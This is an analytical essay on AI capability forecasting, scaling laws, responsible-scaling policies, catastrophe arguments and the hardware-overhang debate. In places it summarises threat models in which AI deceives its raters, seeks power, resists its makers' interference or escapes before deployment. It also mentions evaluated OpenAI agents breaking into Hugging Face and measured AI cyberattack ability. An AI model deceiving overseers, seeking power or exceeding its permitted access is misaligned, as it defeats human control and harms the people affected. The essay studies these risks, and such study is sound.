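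Other trends can reverse. Earlier models had done worse as they grew on Hindsight Neglect, a test of judging whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. GPT-4 did much better, so extending the earlier trend would have given the wrong direction. OpenAI also didn't describe any advance prediction of GPT-4's score on a simulated bar exam, which was in the top 10 per cent of test takers, while its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10 per cent. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training compute, so outsiders couldn't repeat its forecasts.

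### The dispute over sudden abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By this definition, an emergent ability could not be predicted just by extending the smaller models' results. The abilities they listed appeared at amounts of training compute ranging from about 9 × 10^19 FLOP, for adding eight-digit numbers with written working, to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, for telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

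Researchers misread the evidence on that last task. When GPT-3 did no better than chance, its developers suspected that its design was the cause and proposed a different kind of network. Google later got above-chance results from PaLM, which had the same basic design as GPT-3 but was trained with about eight times the compute.

The compute at which an ability appears also depends on the training method. One team found that training models to follow written instructions worsened the performance of models with 7 × 10^21 FLOP or less, and helped only at around 10^23 FLOP. Shortly afterwards, another team got the same behaviour from smaller models of a different design, which a regulatory threshold of 10^23 FLOP would have missed.

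Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps mostly come from how researchers score the answers. They found that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, depended on one of two all-or-nothing scores. One gives credit only if the model's answer matches the correct text exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first.

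Their explanation for long answers is simple arithmetic. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets all L steps right with probability

$$p^{L}$$

Suppose a task has ten steps, one mistake ruins it, and each tenfold increase in compute halves the chance of a mistake at each step:

| Training compute | Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
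|---|---|---|
| 1× | 20% | 0.00001% |
| 10× | 60% | 0.6% |
| 100× | 80% | 11% |
| 1,000× | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000× | 95% | 60% |
| 100,000× | 97.5% | 78% |

The chance of a mistake falls at a steady rate, but the score for the whole task stays near zero and then climbs to 35 per cent over two rows. A small test exaggerates the jump. A model that completes the task 0.6 per cent of the time has a better than even chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, and a researcher might conclude that it can't do the task at all.

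Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the scoring method, using GPT-3 and related models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict score but generated more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, just by choosing a strict enough score.

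Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they couldn't use the loss to predict at what scale the scores would start to rise, so the finding was little help to forecasters.

Some jumps also remain when the score is changed. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) re-scored models on MMLU and a similar benchmark, C-Eval, using the probability each model gave to the correct answer. Performance still stayed flat until training loss fell below a certain point. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found another source of surprise by comparing small models that differed only in their random starting point. Some learned to add longer numbers and others didn't, with few in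 between, even on a continuous measure. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of score accounts for some reported jumps but not all.

Schaeffer's argument should reassure policymakers more about forecasting than about danger. A cyberattack that needs ten steps does no harm if it fails at the ninth, so only the last column of the table matters to the victim. But the argument does offer a chance of warning, because someone who had measured single steps in small models could have seen the rise coming, provided they knew which task to break into steps.

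### How often test scores follow a law

Researchers call a formula that predicts scores on particular tasks a downstream scaling law. In the simplest cases, a task score y depends on the model's error x on text kept out of training:

$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often such a formula fits. They re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, as models improved, scores fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to interpret or showed no trend.

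Small changes in method also altered the results. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and highlighted three on which the groups' trends differed. On a test of common-sense questions, one group's scores rose and fell as models improved, while the other's followed a clean curve. The groups had used different numbers of answer choices, among other things. On one reading test, measuring the models' error on computer code instead of web pages reversed the ranking of two training datasets.

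The 39 per cent figure comes from one collection of tests and isn't the chance that a frontier lab can predict its next model's abilities. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that their two sources may share biases and that better techniques may solve some of the problems. OpenAI had full control of its training recipe and picked a measure that followed a predictable trend. But a developer can't assume that one ability will follow a formula just because another did.

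*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies a reason that results on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict. A forecaster has to predict how a model will spread its probability over the wrong answers as well as how much it will put on the right one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 30 per cent. It answers correctly if the other three options get 25, 25 and 20 per cent, but wrongly if they get 40, 20 and 10.

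The review in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a more reliable pattern, in which models trained on the same data tend to have the same abilities if they have the same loss, even if they differ in size and design. This helps a developer who is scaling up a fixed recipe, but it is less useful across several generations of models because developers keep changing the data.

### Forecasting a dangerous ability from past results

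Government testers usually don't know a company's training recipe, so they look at how quickly results improve over time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates frontier models, does this for cyberattacks. It measures time horizons much as METR does, but on finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, and at a success rate of 80 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon on this measure was 16 minutes.

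In November 2025 AISI estimated that this time horizon was doubling every 8 months, which implies 2.8-fold growth in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which implies 5.9-fold growth. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends. AISI couldn't yet tell whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

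The task suite also couldn't measure precisely how far ahead they were. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The February estimate of the doubling time was based on few models, but leaving out any one of them moved it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Despite that stability, the next two models broke the trend.

A forecast based on training compute would have missed some of the progress. After its first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version of the same model, which became the first to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks. Performance also depends on inference compute. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task to compare them over time. Without the limit, they succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. On the simulated networks, it allows up to 100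 million tokens and expects that more would still improve performance.

Forecasters have also underestimated progress on ordinary benchmarks, as Cotra and the Forecasting Research Institute both acknowledged. Not every forecast has to err this way, but regulators who wait for a predicted date have had good reason to expect the ability before then.

### What rules can require before and after training

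A developer knows how much compute it intends to use, so it can notify a government of a planned training run without knowing what the model will be able to do. But officials who want to impose conditions on the run or stop it need to predict particular abilities, and they have little basis for doing so when small models lack those abilities altogether. Without such a prediction, the main benefit of advance notice is time to prepare tests.

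In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend using training compute, which developers can forecast early, only as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler also do. Measured abilities would then determine when a company must add safeguards. They think direct estimates of risk would be better in principle but are too unreliable to settle the decision.

Testers who have a partly trained or finished model don't need to extrapolate from smaller ones, but they do need to think of the right tests. Ganguli and colleagues point to *AI Dungeon*, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose players found ways to make it discuss any topic. The game's makers had adapted GPT-3 for one purpose, but the model still had its other abilities. Testers can also fail to get a model's best performance. In a discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of Anthropic's stress-testing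 team acknowledged that this had happened to a significant degree in the company's own tests, though the model was far enough below the danger thresholds that the risk of failing to notice it had crossed one was low.

Anthropic tried to set a testing schedule that didn't depend on predicting particular abilities. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model needed a full assessment in either of two cases:

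- It was at least four times ahead of the last fully assessed model in effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements in drawing out its abilities had accumulated.

The second condition was based on elapsed time because Anthropic had no good way to measure how much those improvements added. If Anthropic couldn't show through the full assessment that a model was safely below a danger threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it.

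At the 10.7-fold annual growth in effective compute that Alexander reported, a fourfold increase takes about seven months, so the two conditions would have required tests about equally often. The fourfold interval was based on the assumption that no dangerous ability would go from negligible to serious between two assessments. That assumption holds fairly well in the ten-step example. Starting from the model that completes 0.6 per cent of tasks, tests after each fourfold increase would find success rates of about 5, 15 and 30 per cent, so testers would see the score rising despite the jumps. They would have less warning of an ability with a true tipping point, or one that came from a new way of using the model.

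*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticised Anthropic for promising only to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was necessary, and called for a commitment to carry one out at least every six months.

Anthropic moved to a regular reporting schedule in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy introduced Risk Reports. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company committed to publishing one every three to six months. Each report covers what the models can do, how they might cause harm and what safeguards are in place.

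Anthropic also became less specific about what its tests must show. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, says the company can't yet specify in detail which evaluations would determine whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. The policy instead recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety, but concedes that they may disagree about what counts as a good argument.

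Reporting at fixed intervals covers improvements that a compute trigger would miss, but the faster the field moves, the more models improve between reports. At AISI's February 2026 rate, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete grows about 2.4-fold in six months.

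## Checking whether the case for AI catastrophe needs the scaling hypothesis

People who doubt that larger models will lead to AGI often conclude that AI can't cause a catastrophe, which in this debate usually means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2025), for example, argues that deep neural networks are poor candidates for AGI, and that any threat from the AI race therefore lies in the limits, uses and weak regulation of current systems. This conclusion holds only if nobody builds AGI by another method.

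To find out how much a risk argument depends on scaling, a reader can split it into premises and suppose that larger versions of today's models stop well short of AGI. The reader then asks whether anything still supports each premise. Most arguments for catastrophe use some form of these five:

| Premise | Relation to scaling | If scaling fails |
|---|---|---|
| Very capable AI is possible | Independent | The human brain is still an example of general intelligence |
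| It comes soon | Needs scaling, or a quick replacement | The date is later and much less certain |
| It pursues goals its makers did not intend | Independent, but scaling makes it more urgent | Makers of another kind of AI still have to give it the right goals |
| It can gain decisive power | Independent, but scaling makes it more urgent | Another kind of AI could still outdo people at research, strategy or hacking |
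| Warnings fail or come late | Independent, and scaling may weaken it | A new method could give less warning than a series of ever larger models |

Only the second premise needs the scaling hypothesis. In her essay "Why I am not an AI doomer", the writer Sarah Constantin agreed that AGI is possible and would kill everyone by default, and disputed only that it would come soon through larger language models. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses her essay as an example in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), and thinks she should have picked a different title.

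The third premise is older than language models. A report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) sets out the usual argument for it. People find it hard to specify objectives correctly, as when King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, so a capable AI would probably end up with an objective that differs from ours. Almost any objective would also give it a reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. The report calls these goals logical necessities. That is too strong, since an AI might have a modest objective or refuse to use certain means, but this weakness in the argument doesn't depend on the model's size.

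### Arguments that leave the method open

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, three years before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Bostrom considered several routes to superintelligence, including copying a human brain into software. He argued that superintelligence could be dangerous because a very intelligent system could have almost any final goal, and most final goals would give it similar reasons to seek power.

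The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the argument easier to test by attaching probabilities to it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he considers AI systems that have advanced abilities, make and carry out plans, and understand how power works in the world. He estimated the chance of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

- By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems: 65 per cent.
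- People have strong incentives to build and use them: 80 per cent.
- It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use: 40 per cent.
- Some of these systems seek power and do enormous damage: 65 per cent.
- The problem grows until humanity permanently loses power: 40 per cent.
- That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95 per cent.

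The product of these probabilities is about 5 per cent. He got the same answer from a shorter version with three premises, and optimistic and pessimistic inputs moved it between about 1 and 40 per cent. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

None of the six steps in Carlsmith's argument specifies a training method. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates the first step in terms of what the systems can do, namely outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Scaling affects Carlsmith's estimate through the probability that such systems can be built by 2070. He put this at 65 per cent, based partly on research at Open Philanthropy, including Cotra's biological anchors. Someone who expects scaling to fail might lower it to 30 per cent, which would reduce the overall estimate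 to 2.4 per cent. The other five steps would still imply a risk of about 8 per cent once anyone could build such systems. Some of the risk would also move beyond 2070, the end of the period Carlsmith's estimate covers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more pessimistic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and the current understanding of AI would kill everyone, because training can produce a system that behaves well in tests but doesn't let its makers choose its goals or even read them. That could be true of a small model or a new design. Byrnes puts Yudkowsky among the people who are highly confident that AI will kill everyone but only moderately confident that a language model will do it.

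### Arguments from present training methods

Other writers start from the systems companies are already building, and scaling matters more to their arguments. Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), asks what happens if a company uses human feedback to train one powerful model on many kinds of difficult tasks, with very little innovation in technique. She assumes this method is enough to produce transformative AI, that companies race ahead, and that they take only basic safety measures.

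On those assumptions, she argues, the model learns much about the world, including that people are training it and what they reward. Human raters make mistakes, so a model that tells them what they want to hear will sometimes score better than an honest one. Training then favours a model that pursues high scores or some other goal while appearing helpful. She concludes that once such a model is powerful enough, it no longer needs its makers' approval and has reason to stop them from interfering.

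*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) reaches a similar conclusion for AGI trained with today's methods. Holden Karnofsky makes that condition explicit in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, arguing that disaster is likely by default if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough AI.

If scaling fails, that condition isn't met, and these arguments no longer predict a catastrophe from larger versions of current models. Part of Cotra's reasoning would still apply to any AI that learns from the ratings of fallible people, but not to one that gets its goals in some other way.

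Because these authors assume present methods, they can draw on evidence from current models. Researchers can test whether those models deceive their raters or exploit badly designed rewards, and METR's report on the OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during a 2026 evaluation is directly relevant to Cotra's scenario. This evidence is less informative about an AI built on different principles. Byrnes thinks much of the discussion of language models' behavior might have little bearing on such a system.

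### Byrnes and a cheaper kind of AI

Byrnes doesn't think language models will ever become superintelligent, but a 2025 interview with him gives his probability of doom as 90 per cent. He expects the danger to come from a method that works more like the brain.

*Foom & Doom 1* (2025) argues that the brain's learning algorithm must be fairly simple because its design fits in the genome. The same design allowed people to invent farming, science and rockets. Researchers don't yet know how it does this, but somebody will eventually find an algorithm of similar power. Its guess is that training such an algorithm to human level would take about a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. With GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP as the baseline, that is 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 1/1,900 of the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

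Byrnes explains the speed of the change with a formula from Bostrom:

$$\text{rate of improvement in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve. Forecasters who expect language models to bring a sudden takeoff usually think that recalcitrance is high and rising, but that automated AI researchers will supply even more effort. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be low once someone finds the right method. He expects superintelligence to follow the first impressive result within 30 person-years of research and about two calendar years.

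This view weakens the second premise, since Byrnes puts the new method "probably 5 to 25 years" away. It strengthens the fourth and fifth. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford the training, so governments couldn't find them by watching large data centres. The system might become superintelligent while its developers were still testing it, before it had any customers. Byrnes would be slightly less worried if he believed that current language models could reach superintelligence.

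He offers less support for some of these claims than a sceptic would want. He doesn't argue for his view that language models will fall short, partly because he fears his reasons could help people build the dangerous kind of AI. He also admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much profit at stake, though he gives exceptions such as Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay argues that a weak version of the new method would come first, and that developers would combine it with language models and run it on far more chips. The commenter expects someone to use a large cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The commenter also estimates from DeepMind's Go programs that going from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play would take 30 to 300 times more compute.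 This is a good reason to expect more warning than Byrnes does, since companies have a strong incentive to use a half-finished method that works, but it is a weaker reason to expect safety, because superintelligence would still arrive, only more slowly.

Progress on benchmarks doesn't settle whether language models will fall short. In a note added in June 2026, Byrnes compared them to chess engines, which improve every year but will never take over the world. He regretted using the word "plateau" because he expects language models to stay bad at certain crucial things even if they keep improving at others. His example of a missing ability is founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. If a language model did that, it would be strong evidence against his view.

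### Which premises the critics reject

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make an argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that doesn't depend on scaling failing. They argue that progress in AI methods, the building of useful applications, and the adoption of those applications each have their own pace. A model can do well in tests long before anyone turns it into a reliable product, and organisations then need years to change how they work. They expect the large economic effects to take decades, during which people would stay in charge of AI and more and more jobs would consist of controlling it. They also consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

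They therefore dispute the premises about speed, power and warnings. If they are right, even rapid gains from scaling would leave society time to adapt. They would prefer governments to use that time to build resilience to attacks and accidents rather than to restrict which models companies can release. But a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience.

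AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects six claims from *AI as Normal Technology*, among them that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without first giving it the right goals. Slow adoption protects against an AI that gains influence through the businesses that use it, but not against the one in Byrnes's scenario, which escapes before it has any users. The two sides would have to settle whether an AI inside one company could gain decisive power without wide adoption, and neither can answer that from data on how quickly firms buy software.

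The philosopher David Thorstad challenges the fourth premise at an earlier step. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he argues that AI is unlikely to improve itself at an accelerating rate, because good ideas get harder to find and any process that speeds up eventually hits a bottleneck. Scaling laws partly support his argument, because they show diminishing returns. But Davidson built diminishing returns into his takeoff model and still got a median of about three years, so diminishing returns alone don't rule out a fast takeoff. Carlsmith's argument also doesn't require a fast takeoff, since many systems could gain power gradually.

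Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus are the best-known sceptics of scaling language models, but they draw different conclusions about risk. LeCun expects researchers to reach human-level AI with other designs, and thinks it will be safe because intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate and engineers can build in objectives and guardrails. His confidence rests on rejecting the third premise, and his doubts about language models don't support it. A new design would need its own evidence that the guardrails work. Marcus signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments even though he doubted that such systems were close to AGI. He worries about what people will do with powerful but unreliable AI, a danger that doesn't depend on scaling or superintelligence.

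A sceptic who accepts the other premises can still say that a new method is too far off to matter. On his blog, Scott Alexander answers this in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He says that LeCun expects the first AGIs to come from deep learning but not from language models, while Marcus expects deep learning combined with something else. Alexander then estimates how long the next breakthrough will take using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a years will probably last about as long again. One way to write it is

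$$P(\text{wait longer than } t \text{ years}) = \frac{a}{a+t}$$

The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for an advance of that size is nine years, with a 25 per cent chance of one within three years. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25 per cent chance of one within about five years.

The rule is only a way to guess in the absence of other information. It also estimates when the next big advance will come, and that advance might not lead to AGI. If there were a 50 per cent chance that it would, the 25 per cent estimate would fall to 12.5 per cent. Alexander's reply is therefore more useful as an argument against certainty that AGI is decades away than as a forecast of when it will arrive.

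### What the AAAI survey asked

In a survey for the same AAAI report, 76 per cent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Sceptics quote this figure most often. A panel of 24 researchers prepared the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and received 475 survey responses from the wider AAAI community. About 67 per cent of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19 per cent in corporate research, around a fifth were students, and 53 per cent were in North America.

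News reports changed the question slightly. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described it as being about scaling up large language models, but the question's wording was "current AI approaches", which is broader. The article also presented the 76 per cent as a share of all 475 respondents. Respondents could choose which topics to answer, and only 31 per cent answered the questions on embodied AI, for example, so the 76 per cent may be a share of fewer people.

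The result is evidence that many AI researchers doubted the scaling hypothesis at the time. Some of them seem to have thought that AI also needed symbolic techniques, which work with explicit rules and logic. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62 per cent thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic.

But the question doesn't measure belief in risk, because it didn't cover whether AGI would arrive by another route, when it would arrive, or whether it would be dangerous. Byrnes could have answered "very unlikely" while putting the chance of doom at 90 per cent, and someone who expected AGI to be harmless could have answered "very likely". The survey's questions on ethics and safety don't provide this information either, because they covered matters such as the most pressing ethical challenges, where 75 per cent chose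 misinformation.

### Splitting the probability by route

A reader who loses confidence in scaling can work out what should happen to their estimate of catastrophe by treating each route to advanced AI separately:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = \sum_i P(\text{route}_i) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{route}_i)$$

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose someone gives a 60 per cent chance that scaling gets to advanced AI first, 30 per cent that a new method does, and 10 per cent that nobody builds it before 2100. If they think either kind of AI would have a 10 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe, their total chance of catastrophe is 6 + 3 = 9 per cent.

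They then lower the scaling route to 20 per cent and reassign the other 40 points, giving 30 to a new method and 10 to no advanced AI this century. The total becomes 2 + 6 = 8 per cent.

The timing changes much more. Suppose that, if scaling works, there is a 70 per cent chance that it does so by 2035 and a 30 per cent chance that it takes until 2036–2050. For a new method, the chances are 10 per cent by 2035, 40 per cent in 2036–2050 and 50 per cent later. Treating any catastrophe as following soon after the AI arrives gives:

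| Period | Risk with scaling at 60% | Risk with scaling at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| By 2035 | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| 2036–2050 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 2051–2100 | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| Total | 9.0% | 8.0% |

The risk before 2036 falls by more than half, while the risk over the century falls by only a ninth. If a catastrophe happens, its median date moves from 2035 to about 2045.

The most common mistake is to remove the scaling route without moving its probability elsewhere. That would give 2 + 3 = 5 per cent, which is right only if all 40 percentage points belong to the case where nobody builds advanced AI before 2100.

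The result also depends on which route is more dangerous. If x is the probability taken away from scaling, f is the share of it that moves to a new method, and r is the risk on each route, then the total changes by

$$x\,(f\,r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{scaling}})$$

In the example, the change in total risk is 0.4 × (0.75 × 0.10 − 0.10), a fall of one percentage point. If safety researchers used the extra years to halve the risk from a new method to 5 per cent, the same change of mind would lower the total risk from 7.5 to 5 per cent.

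Losing confidence in scaling can also raise the total risk. In a comment on *The Problem*, an essay on the danger of superintelligence, one reader judged that AI takeover would be about a third as likely if people first had three years to work with near-human AI. Suppose that scaling provides such a period and a new method doesn't, so that the risk is 3.3 per cent with scaling and 10 per cent with a new method. Less confidence in scaling would then raise the total from 5 to about 6.7 per cent.

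## Weighing the hardware-overhang argument against a pause

Some people who take AI risk seriously still oppose a pause in training, because they think it would make later progress more sudden. They worry about a hardware overhang: computing power that exists but that nobody yet uses for the largest possible training run, so that capability could jump when somebody does. The argument goes like this:

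1. Governments or companies stop training runs above a certain size.
2. Chip makers keep improving their chips, and companies keep buying them.
3. The limit ends, and developers can quickly train a model far larger than any before it.
4. The new model is far more capable, and no models of intermediate ability came before it.
5. People have less time to adapt to each level of ability than they would have had with steady progress.

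The fourth step relies on the scaling hypothesis. Someone who expects larger models to stop improving has little reason to fear the jump, but also less reason to want a pause.

### From Bostrom to the pause letter

The term "hardware overhang" first referred to running AI systems, not training them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered the possibility that the software for human-level AI would arrive late, when enough computers already existed to run vast numbers of copies at high speed. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines the term the same way. This kind of overhang exists without a pause. A commenter on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) guessed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips and could run it on about eight, which would mean the training cluster could have run over a thousand copies.

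In February 2023 Sam Altman used the overhang argument to support building AGI sooner. He wrote in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a gradual transition to AGI would be safer than a sudden one, and that building it sooner would probably make the takeoff slower because there would be "less of a compute overhang". He also thought the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast their training compute grew.

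A reader in the discussion *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond* pointed out that AGI could take ten years in two ways. Researchers might work for ten years and then succeed, or stop for ten years and then build it almost immediately. A pause resembles the second case, in which chips improve while nobody uses them for larger training runs.

The following month, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on technological risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. According to *Pause Advocacy*, the letter gathered over 30,000 signatures. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued against a pause, partly on the grounds that ending it suddenly would make a fast takeoff more likely. A critic agreed that lifting every limit at once would be dangerous but said nobody had proposed it.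 He wanted governments to prepare lasting international rules allowing developers to train only systems they had shown to be safe. Belrose replied that such an agreement was very unlikely, so the world would end up with a partial, temporary pause anyway.

Overhang was a secondary objection for her. She put the risk of extinction from a technical failure to align AI at 1 to 2 per cent, and the chance of tyranny at 30 to 40 per cent if a global pause worked. With those numbers, she would oppose a pause even if it caused no jump in AI capabilities.

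### Buying chips while warning about overhang

About a year after Altman's essay, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he was seeking up to $7 trillion to expand chip production. In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, published in Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely objected that this would enlarge the overhang Altman had warned about. Lovely doubted that Altman would raise the full sum, but calculated that even 1 per cent of it would nearly double the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment. He later wrote that events had supported his objection, since OpenAI secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025.

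More chips would let more copies of a powerful system run and would leave more computing power available if a pause came later. This holds even if, as a defender of Altman could answer, chips in constant use for training don't add to an unused stock. Lovely's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that concern about overhang guided OpenAI's decisions. It doesn't show that a pause would be harmless, and anyone who accepts the overhang argument also has a reason to slow chip production.

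### The size of the jump after two years

Suppose the largest training runs would have grown fivefold a year without a freeze. If companies keep buying chips at the rate this requires, then after two years they can train a model with

$$5^2 = 25$$

times as much compute as the last one. If they stop buying chips, their stock stays the same and only price-performance improves. At Cotra's assumed rate of one doubling every 2.5 years, the same budget would buy

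$$2^{2/2.5} \approx 1.7$$

times as much compute, and only after companies had ordered and installed new chips.

Researchers might also find better algorithms during the freeze by running small experiments. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year and nobody uses the improvements in a frontier model until the freeze ends, they add a factor of nine:

| During the two-year freeze | Compute | Efficiency | Jump in effective compute |
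|---|---|---|---|
| Chip buying continues, methods stay the same | 25× | 1× | 25× |
| Chip buying and research on methods continue | 25× | 9× | 225× |
| Chip buying stops, methods stay the same | 1.7× | 1× | 1.7× |
| Chip buying stops, research on methods continues | 1.7× | 9× | 16× |

Under a fixed cap on FLOP, by contrast, developers could use better methods in models below the cap, so the ninefold gain would arrive gradually, leaving a 25-fold jump at the end.

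Fivefold annual growth is also a high estimate. The figures in Alexander's review of Cotra's forecast imply that physical compute grew about 3.6-fold a year, which would make the two-year gap 13-fold. Even at fivefold annual growth, the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have left a gap of only about 2.2-fold.

Having the chips doesn't guarantee that developers can catch up after a pause. In *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman considers whether developers would return at once to where they would have been without a two-year pause, or resume at the old rate and stay two years behind. He expects something in between. A company would do better at a 10^28 FLOP training run if it had done a 10^27 FLOP run a year earlier, and better models also bring in the revenue, investment and staff that make the next ones possible.

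Even if developers caught up completely after the pause, they would only reach the level they would have reached anyway. To show that the pause would do net harm, a critic also has to show that reaching that level suddenly would be more dangerous than reaching it through two years of steady progress, and that the added danger would outweigh anything gained during the pause.

### What safety research would have to achieve

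One way to compare the two effects is to let *m* be the factor by which the jump raises the risk of catastrophe, and *s* the factor by which safety research during the freeze changes it, relative to the research that would have happened anyway. Ignoring other costs and benefits, the freeze lowers the risk if

$$s \times m < 1$$

If the jump doubles the risk, the additional research has to cut it by more than half for the pause to reduce risk overall. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of an AI pause in which, as an illustrative figure, each year of safety research multiplies the danger at every later level of capability by about 0.36. At that rate, about eight months of extra research would halve the danger.

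But a freeze followed by a complete catch-up adds no extra months. To break even, researchers would have to do 32 months of work in 24, a third faster than normal. Gan assumes that safety research normally gets 5 per cent of a developer's compute and would go 1.5 times as fast with four times that share. By his formula, raising the share to about 14 per cent would be enough.

If developers instead resumed at the old rate, the world would gain two full years of research and there would be no jump. Gan's figure would then imply that the danger fell by 87 per cent.

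Belrose expected a pause to slow safety research. She argued that before GPT-3, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and produced theories that helped very little. Altman similarly wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. If researchers worked half as fast with only old models, a two-year freeze followed by a complete catch-up in capabilities would set them back a year. By Gan's figure, the danger would then be 2.8 times higher, without counting the effect of the jump itself.

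Gan's calibration can't settle that dispute, because he assumes that safety research is equally productive whatever models researchers have. He also chose the 0.36 to fit the AI Futures Project's guess that strict safety rules would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. The calculation mainly shows that the two sides would need to measure how much of the gap developers could close at once and how much researchers can learn from models that are no longer improving.

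### Heninger's search for precedents

For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger searched a database of 135 cost and production records and 21 case studies of technological progress, several hundred graphs in all. He looked for steady growth, then a pause, then a fast return to the old trend. The pause had to have an outside cause, such as a war or a law, and better inputs had to explain the recovery. He separately considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

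He found only one partial match, the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 as the Second World War diverted industry to other work, while engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft. Private buyers couldn't easily get these engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose rapidly for two years, then stalled again without quite reaching the old trend. Optical cables fitted the pattern better, but their pause had a technical cause, since engineers needed three improvements at once to make the next generation work.

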